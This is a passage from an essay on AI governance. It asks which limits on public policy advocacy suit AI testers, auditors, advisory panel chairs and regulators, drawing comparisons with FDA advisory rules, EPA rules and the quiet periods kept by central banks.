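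Drug regulators can recruit from a large medical profession, but far fewer people can test frontier AI models, though exactly how many is uncertain. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, but some important work outside government involves very few people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single METR employee carried out the first assessment inside a frontier company, spending three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. When METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

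People in this workforce also move from AI companies to evaluators, as Jade Leung, Collin Burns and the former OpenAI economist at METR did. These cases do not show how common such moves are, but they suggest that a ban on advocacy would work badly alongside conflict-of-interest rules. If an agency had already ruled out recent company employees, the ban would also exclude many of the people who had never worked for a company.

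In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want waiting periods for people who move from AI companies to auditors or the reverse. They also warn that it may be hard to find enough disinterested auditors quickly without training academics for the work. Academics are freer than most company employees to say what they think about policy. Excluding those who had done so would shrink the group that Brundage and colleagues hope to recruit from, much as Pruitt's rule affected university scientists most.

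Their paper is policy advocacy, since it urges governments to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, although authors do not necessarily agree with every recommendation. Under a strict ban, these evaluators could not have co-written it, and policymakers would have had to design audits with less help from people who have tried to do them. AI companies' executives and lobbyists could still have given their views.

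### An example with 40 experts

Suppose 40 people are qualified to test for some risk from AI. Of these, 24 are worried about the risk, and 18 of them have said so publicly. The other 16 are not worried, and four of them have said so publicly. An agency then bars everyone who has taken a public position.

The ban removes 22 people and leaves 18, of whom 6 are worried and 12 are not. The worried share falls from 60 to 33 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has appeared. If the agency picks a team of three at random, the chance that nobody on it is worried rises from about 6 per cent to about 27 per cent, which could affect how hard the team looks for danger.

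The direction of the skew depends entirely on who speaks more:

| Who has spoken | Worried experts left | Unworried experts left | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| 18 worried, 4 unworried | 6 | 12 | 33% |
| 12 worried, 8 unworried | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 6 worried, 12 unworried | 18 | 4 | 82% |

If half of the worried experts and half of the unworried experts have spoken publicly, the ban removes half of the agency's candidates but leaves the proportions unchanged. If the unworried are more likely to have spoken, more than four in five of the remaining candidates are worried. People who support a ban because they think AI evaluators are too alarmed could therefore end up with more alarmed evaluators if they have misjudged who speaks out.

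The example treats silent and outspoken experts as equally open-minded, which may understate the ban's benefits. The 18 who remain might be easier to persuade than the 22 who leave. But some people stay silent because their employer forbids them to comment or because they dislike attention, and the ban treats them the same as people who are undecided.

Experts would also adapt once they knew about the ban. Suppose half of the 18 worried speakers and half of the four unworried ones had kept quiet to stay eligible. The agency could then choose from 29 people, 52 per cent of them worried, which is much closer to the original balance. But the public would have heard from 11 experts instead of 22, and the 11 who kept quiet would hold the same opinions as before, now hidden from the agency.

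The strength of this deterrence is unknown. It would probably be strongest among young researchers, who have the most future jobs to lose, and among people planning a career in government. Even forms on which candidates only list their past statements, like those of the National Academies and the European Commission, may make some people more cautious.

### Advising without deciding

Supporters of a ban can reply that little of this expertise need be lost, because outspoken experts could still publish papers, testify to legislators and advise the officials who decide. In rare cases, the FDA used a version of this arrangement, a limited waiver that let advisers join a discussion but not vote. Lurie and colleagues found that the FDA restricted what members and voting consultants could do in only about 1 per cent of their appearances at meetings.

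The reply is convincing when the decision is a separate step, such as a vote or a signature. A minister deciding whether to license a model can hear from a campaigner without giving the campaigner any power over the licence. But this is an argument against what the EPA did, since the agency excluded grant holders from committees that only gave advice.

Testing is harder to separate in this way, because much of an evaluator's knowledge comes from doing the test. METR's employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities at Anthropic. An equally skilled person without access to the company's systems could not have told a legislator about them. Charnock and colleagues argue that some risks inside AI companies are difficult or impossible to assess securely from material the companies can share with outsiders.

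Advisers also depend on other people to use their help. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues cite this case to argue that taking part in an evaluation does not give anyone authority over its design. Outspoken experts who could only advise might suggest a test, but someone else would decide whether to run it and how hard to push the model. Supporters of a ban may want that, and it is reasonable if enough skilled people remain to make those choices well.

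The reply also makes it harder for its supporters to defend excluding outspoken evaluators. Most AI evaluators have no power to order anything, so if it is safe for outspoken people to advise, it should usually be safe for them to evaluate. To justify excluding them, supporters would have to show that a test result is closer to a decision than to advice. That may be true where a law bans any model that fails a particular test, because the official who receives the result has little left to decide.

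## Which limits on advocacy suit which roles?

An official whose test result automatically bans a model needs tighter limits on advocacy than one whose report a minister may ignore. Organisations can choose from at least eight kinds of limit and combine most of them.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban on policy advocacy | Most public signs of partiality | Expert voices in public debate, and many candidates for the job | Keeping opinions private, or letting allies speak for them |
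| Ban on discussing matters pending before the body | Public prejudgment of a live case | Little, if cases are short | Speaking just before a case opens, or hinting without naming anyone |
| Ban on committing to a result | Promises that evidence could not change | Very little | Adding "probably" to what is really a promise |
| Quiet period | Last-minute pressure and leaks | Explanation when people most want it | Speaking the day before it starts |
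| Disclosure of past positions | Hidden opinions | Some privacy, and perhaps some candidates | Leaving out informal remarks |
| Recusal | A biased person's influence on one case | That person's skill, and some time | Refusing to step aside |
| Balanced membership | A one-sided group | A longer search for members | Appointing weak opponents |
| Separating those who test from those who decide | One person both finding the facts and imposing the penalty | More staff, and deciders who may misread a test | Writing a report that seems to allow only one decision |

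Of the eight limits, only recusal, balance and separation restrict what a biased person can do. The other five control what people say or reveal, so they do little to constrain an evaluator who made up their mind long ago and says nothing about it.

A ban on committing to a result, like the one for American judges, seems to be the least burdensome limit on speech, because people can take a full part in a debate about AI policy without announcing how they will rule on a particular model.

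A ban on discussing pending matters works better if it covers only the model being tested and its developer. A busy institute is nearly always testing a model, so if staff had to avoid every subject related to a current test, the rule would become a general ban.

### Quiet periods at central banks

Quiet periods are most familiar from central banks. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets short-term US interest rates, normally meets eight times a year. Under the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Policy on External Communications of Committee Participants* (2026), members may not discuss the economy or monetary policy with the public from the second Saturday before each meeting until the end of the day after it. The Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* lists eight 13-day blackouts for 2026, a total of 104 days. On the other 261 days, members are "free to explain their individual views", but they still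 may not predict what the committee will do, describe their colleagues' opinions or give private hints to anyone who could profit from them.

The Bank of England has a similar rule for the nine people who set British interest rates. Under its *MPC external communications code*, the quiet period starts when the committee begins its deliberations, usually eight or nine days before it announces a decision. The Bank's stated aim is to prevent "undue public speculation or market volatility". There is some evidence that this danger is real. *Purdah* (Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2009) confirmed that financial markets are substantially more sensitive to the Fed's statements around its meetings.

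Neither bank justifies its quiet period as fairness to a particular company, because an interest rate applies to everybody. An AI regulator's quiet period would instead help a company believe that the people judging it were still open to its arguments, which was also the concern in the Newfoundland telephone case.

Even central bankers often break the rule. Rieder and Gnan (2021), in *The (Not So) Quiet Period*, studied confidential records from the European Central Bank, whose members must keep quiet for seven days before a meeting. They found 134 breaches in 131 quiet periods between 2008 and 2021, or 14 per cent of the statements on record. There may have been more, because Gnan and Rieder (2021), in *Who talks during monetary policy quiet periods and why*, found loopholes in the way the bank classified statements. Members broke the rule more often when inflation in their own countries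 was further from the bank's target, so they seem most likely to break it when they have most reason to speak.

The typical breach moved markets up to twice as much as the typical speech between meetings, although breaches did not predict changes in policy. Silence may make the few who break it more influential. If an AI institute's staff all stopped speaking publicly while they tested a model, one tester's careless remark about it could attract more attention than it deserved.

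Officials can also defeat the purpose of a quiet period without breaking it. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says no more market hints as October blackout begins* (2026), at least five Fed officials publicly gave some version of the same "no urgency" message in the two weeks before the October blackout. Listeners therefore knew roughly what these officials thought before the blackout began.

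A quiet period also needs a definite decision and a date. In November 2026 the Fed announced that one of its 2027 meetings would discuss strategy without a vote on rates. Around the same time, its calendar of blackout dates disappeared from its website. *The Curious Case of the Vanished FOMC Blackout Schedule* (Cloud Y, 2026) asked whether a meeting with no vote still needs a blackout. Read literally, the Fed's policy covers every regularly scheduled meeting. AI tests rarely have dates that everyone knows in advance, so a testing body would have to choose when its quiet period starts, such as the day it tells a company which model it will examine.

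### Why rate-setters can argue in public

Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, openly disagree with each other between meetings. Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, shows that they were already free to discuss their views in speeches and with the press in the committee's first year. HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, recruits four of the nine members from outside the Bank to bring in new expertise and thinking. It would be odd to appoint people for their independent views and then stop the public from hearing them.

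This arrangement works partly because the Bank publishes how each member voted. Anyone can compare a member's speeches with their votes, and members may explain a vote once the minutes are out. The committee votes again within weeks, so it can correct a mistake quickly, and new figures on prices or jobs make it easier for members to change their minds. A stubborn member also has only one vote in nine. In the speech *Independence and responsibility* (Mondo Visione, 2015), an outside member notes the general view that committees which vote make better decisions on average than individuals do.

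AI evaluators share some of these advantages. Developers release new models often, and Kalkar and colleagues describe a bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, under which licensed evaluators would assess large developers every six months. An evaluator who had criticised one model in public would soon have a chance to report fairly on the next. But evaluators do not cast recorded votes, and the public often cannot see their results, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an outspoken evaluator has changed their mind. If the EU's scientific panel published how each member votes on its alerts, members could argue in public more safely, though some might become more reluctant to change sides.

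Arguing in public has drawbacks. City AM's *Our helpful advice to the Bank’s ratesetters* complains that traders have to keep revising their expectations as ratesetters contradict each other. Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Fed in May 2026, thinks markets have come to depend too much on its guidance, according to Rugaber's *Warsh's gamble* (2026). He has said little about his own views, and from 2028 the Fed will hold only six rate votes a year. William English, a former Fed official, objected to combining less communication with fewer votes, and is quoted in Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026): "The longer the gap, the more communication does matter." Likewise, members of an AI panel that reports once a year have more need to explain themselves between reports than members of one that publishes every month.

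An institution's other officials can still speak publicly when its chair stays quiet. Campbell (2026), in *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits*, found that Fed officials other than the chair have spoken increasingly often over the last few decades.

Panel members can share their own opinions publicly without revealing what happened in a meeting. Warsh reviewed the Bank of England's practices in 2014 and, according to LSE's *Warsh Review*, strongly defended full and frank deliberation. The Bank publishes transcripts of its decision meetings only after eight years. A panel on AI could similarly let members give interviews while keeping its drafts and internal arguments confidential.

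The Bank of England's rate-setters may argue publicly about the interest rate decisions they will make, but they may not campaign about decisions that belong to ministers. They may not question the inflation target, which the government sets, and they may comment on government policy only where it directly affects their committee's legal objectives. Proposals for AI evaluators usually do the opposite, allowing general statements about policy and restricting comments on the models being evaluated. Under the Bank's approach, an evaluator could say that a model was close to a dangerous threshold but could not call for a ban on superintelligence.

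Staying out of political disputes beyond monetary policy suits unelected central bankers because it helps them keep their power over interest rates. AI safety evaluators have no such power to protect, so the argument for keeping them out of policy debates is weaker.

The Fed is also stricter with its staff than with the policymakers who vote on rates. Staff may publish research on how past policies worked, but they should not give personal opinions about future rate decisions. An AI tester resembles these economists more than a rate-setter, because both supply evidence for a decision someone else makes. But an economist who comments on the next decision could seem to reveal the committee's thinking. A tester who calls for a new law reveals nothing about a test, though the comparison is closer when the tester knows an unpublished result.

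### Four roles

The limits should be strictest where a person can bind others, judges a named company and produces results that nobody else can check.

A tester at a government institute judges particular models but usually can't issue orders, and other testers can repeat at least the automated parts of the work. The tester should be free to argue about AI policy in general and should disclose those positions to the institute. While testing a model, the tester should not comment on it or its developer outside official reports, and should never promise a result. A colleague with different expectations can review the choices that depend most on judgment, such as how hard to push the model, and blind scoring can help where practical.

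The director of a testing institute has more influence than its staff over what is tested, and the public will find it harder to separate the director's opinions from the institute's. The Bank of England's *FPC external communications code* allows members of the Financial Policy Committee, which oversees financial stability, to give their own views on topics where the committee has no formal position, but only the Governor may speak for the committee. A testing institute could likewise give staff wide freedom to express their own views and expect more restraint from its director.

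An auditor always judges a named company, often using evidence that outsiders will never see. Auditors can reasonably argue for or against AI laws, but they should not give overall verdicts on a company they are about to audit. An auditor who has recently given such a verdict should step aside from that audit. Kalkar and colleagues suggest sending disputed findings to evaluators who had no part in the original work, and publishing the scope, result and limitations of every evaluation. Both measures would make an auditor's bias easier to detect, whether or not the auditor had spoken in public.

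Members of an advisory panel usually review published evidence that their critics can also read, and governments can reject their advice, so disclosure and a balanced membership are generally enough. If the panel judges a specific model, as the EU's panel does when it votes on an alert, a member who has publicly condemned that model or its developer should not vote.

A regulator who can fine a company or ban a model needs the tightest limits. The courts tolerate much general speech from officials who write rules, and an AI agency can too. But once the agency opens a case against a company, the officials who will decide it should stop commenting on that company and its conduct. Someone else should rule on any request that they recuse themselves.

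The same officials should not run the tests and impose the penalties. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested an agency that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release. Such an agency could give the two jobs to different people, which could let its testers speak more freely than its decision-makers. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar separation in licensing, so that whoever licenses evaluators does not also carry out evaluations. The draft Great American AI Act would instead have the US centre do both.

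It is less clear whether people who step aside should also stay silent. The Bank of England requires recused rate-setters to get approval before giving speeches on the subject, which makes it harder for them to influence the colleagues who are still deciding. An authority that imposes fines could reasonably do the same for the length of a case. But the rule could silence a tester for an entire career if they stepped aside because of an opinion about AI in general.

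### Three cases

The table shows how each limit would apply to three hypothetical cases. In the first, a government tester signs a call to halt the development of superintelligence. In the second, an auditor posts online that a company is reckless, a month before auditing it. In the third, the chair of an advisory panel that is still drafting its report urges governments to pause AI development.

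| Limit | The tester | The auditor | The panel chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ban on pending matters | Allowed, unless the institute is advising on a halt | Forbidden if the audit already counts as pending | Forbidden if the panel is considering a pause |
| Ban on committing to a result | Allowed | Doubtful | Allowed, unless the chair predicts the report's findings |
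| Two-week quiet period | Allowed, unless a related report is due | Allowed | Allowed until the last two weeks |
| Disclosure | The tester tells the institute | The audit report mentions the post | The panel's report mentions the statement |
| Recusal | No obvious case to step out of | Another auditor takes over | Somebody else edits the passages on a pause |
| Balance | A colleague who disagrees joins the test | A second auditor reviews the work | A co-chair who opposes a pause joins the panel |
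| Separating testers and deciders | Little change, since ministers already decide | Somebody else decides on any penalty | Little change, since governments already decide |

A general ban treats the three alike, although the auditor's post does far more damage to a fair assessment than the tester's signature does.

The tester should probably be allowed to sign the statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its proposed prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't name any company or commit signatories to any test result. It would also be hard to call partisan, since according to CyberScoop the signatories include both Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.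 Recusal would be a poor response because the statement concerns every frontier developer, so the tester would have almost nothing left to test. But if ministers later asked the tester's institute whether scientists had reached the required consensus, somebody else should write the answer.

This conclusion assumes that the tester signs as a private person and has any clearance the employer requires. Signing as the institute's director would be more of a problem, because many people would think the signature represents the institute's position.

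The auditor should step aside. "Reckless" is close to a verdict on the safety practices being audited, even if the auditor has not promised to fail the company. Disclosing the post would let readers allow for it, but it would not give the company a fair hearing. A quiet period as short as a central bank's would not have covered the post, and neither would a ban on discussing pending matters if the matter became pending only when the audit began. The ban should therefore start when the auditor bids for the work or accepts it, and the auditor should disclose anything they have said about the company in, say, the previous year.

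The auditor could have made a useful criticism and kept the job by limiting it to the kind of specific point METR lets its own staff make. The company can answer a specific criticism or fix the problem, but it can do little about being called reckless.

The limits on the chair's advocacy depend on what governments have asked the panel to do. If the panel only describes evidence, it does not have to decide on a pause, and the chair can argue for one as a private person. If the panel has to advise on a pause, the chair has taken a public position on the main question before colleagues have finished considering it. The chair should then stop campaigning until the report is out and leave the relevant chapter to somebody else.

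Either way, the chair should not tell an interviewer that the report will support a pause. That would pressure the other authors to agree, because disagreeing would embarrass the chair in public. The Fed bars its rate-setters from predicting the committee's decisions, and the same rule would suit a panel. Banning all comment throughout drafting could silence the authors for a year, so it makes more sense to start a quiet period when they begin to agree on the final text.

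### Officials who oppose regulation

These limits should not depend on which side a person takes. Before deciding on a complaint about a statement, a manager could rewrite the statement to say the opposite and check whether the decision would change.

Testers should be as free to sign a letter urging governments to leave AI development alone as to sign one calling for a halt. A panel chair who calls for the repeal of AI laws while the panel is advising on them should stop campaigning, and so should one who calls for a pause. An auditor who posts that a company is the most responsible in the industry, a month before auditing it, should step aside for having already announced a verdict, even if the accountants' rules on advocacy do not cover such a post.

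General scepticism is harder to judge. An auditor who says that all AI audits are a waste of money has not named a company, so could keep the role under a rule that covers only comments about named companies. But readers may doubt that this auditor will look hard for problems, just as they may suspect a tester who expects a catastrophe of looking too hard. Disclosure and a second reviewer would be reasonable in both cases.

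A regulator who says that the state should never fine an AI company has committed to a result and should not decide whether to fine one. But this regulator is much less likely to face a challenge than one who says that no model is safe to release. The company has no reason to object, and the people whom a dangerous model might harm may not know that the case exists. An agency that relies on companies to object will therefore mostly find out about officials who are too hard on them. An ethics official who can raise the problem without waiting for a complaint would help to correct this.
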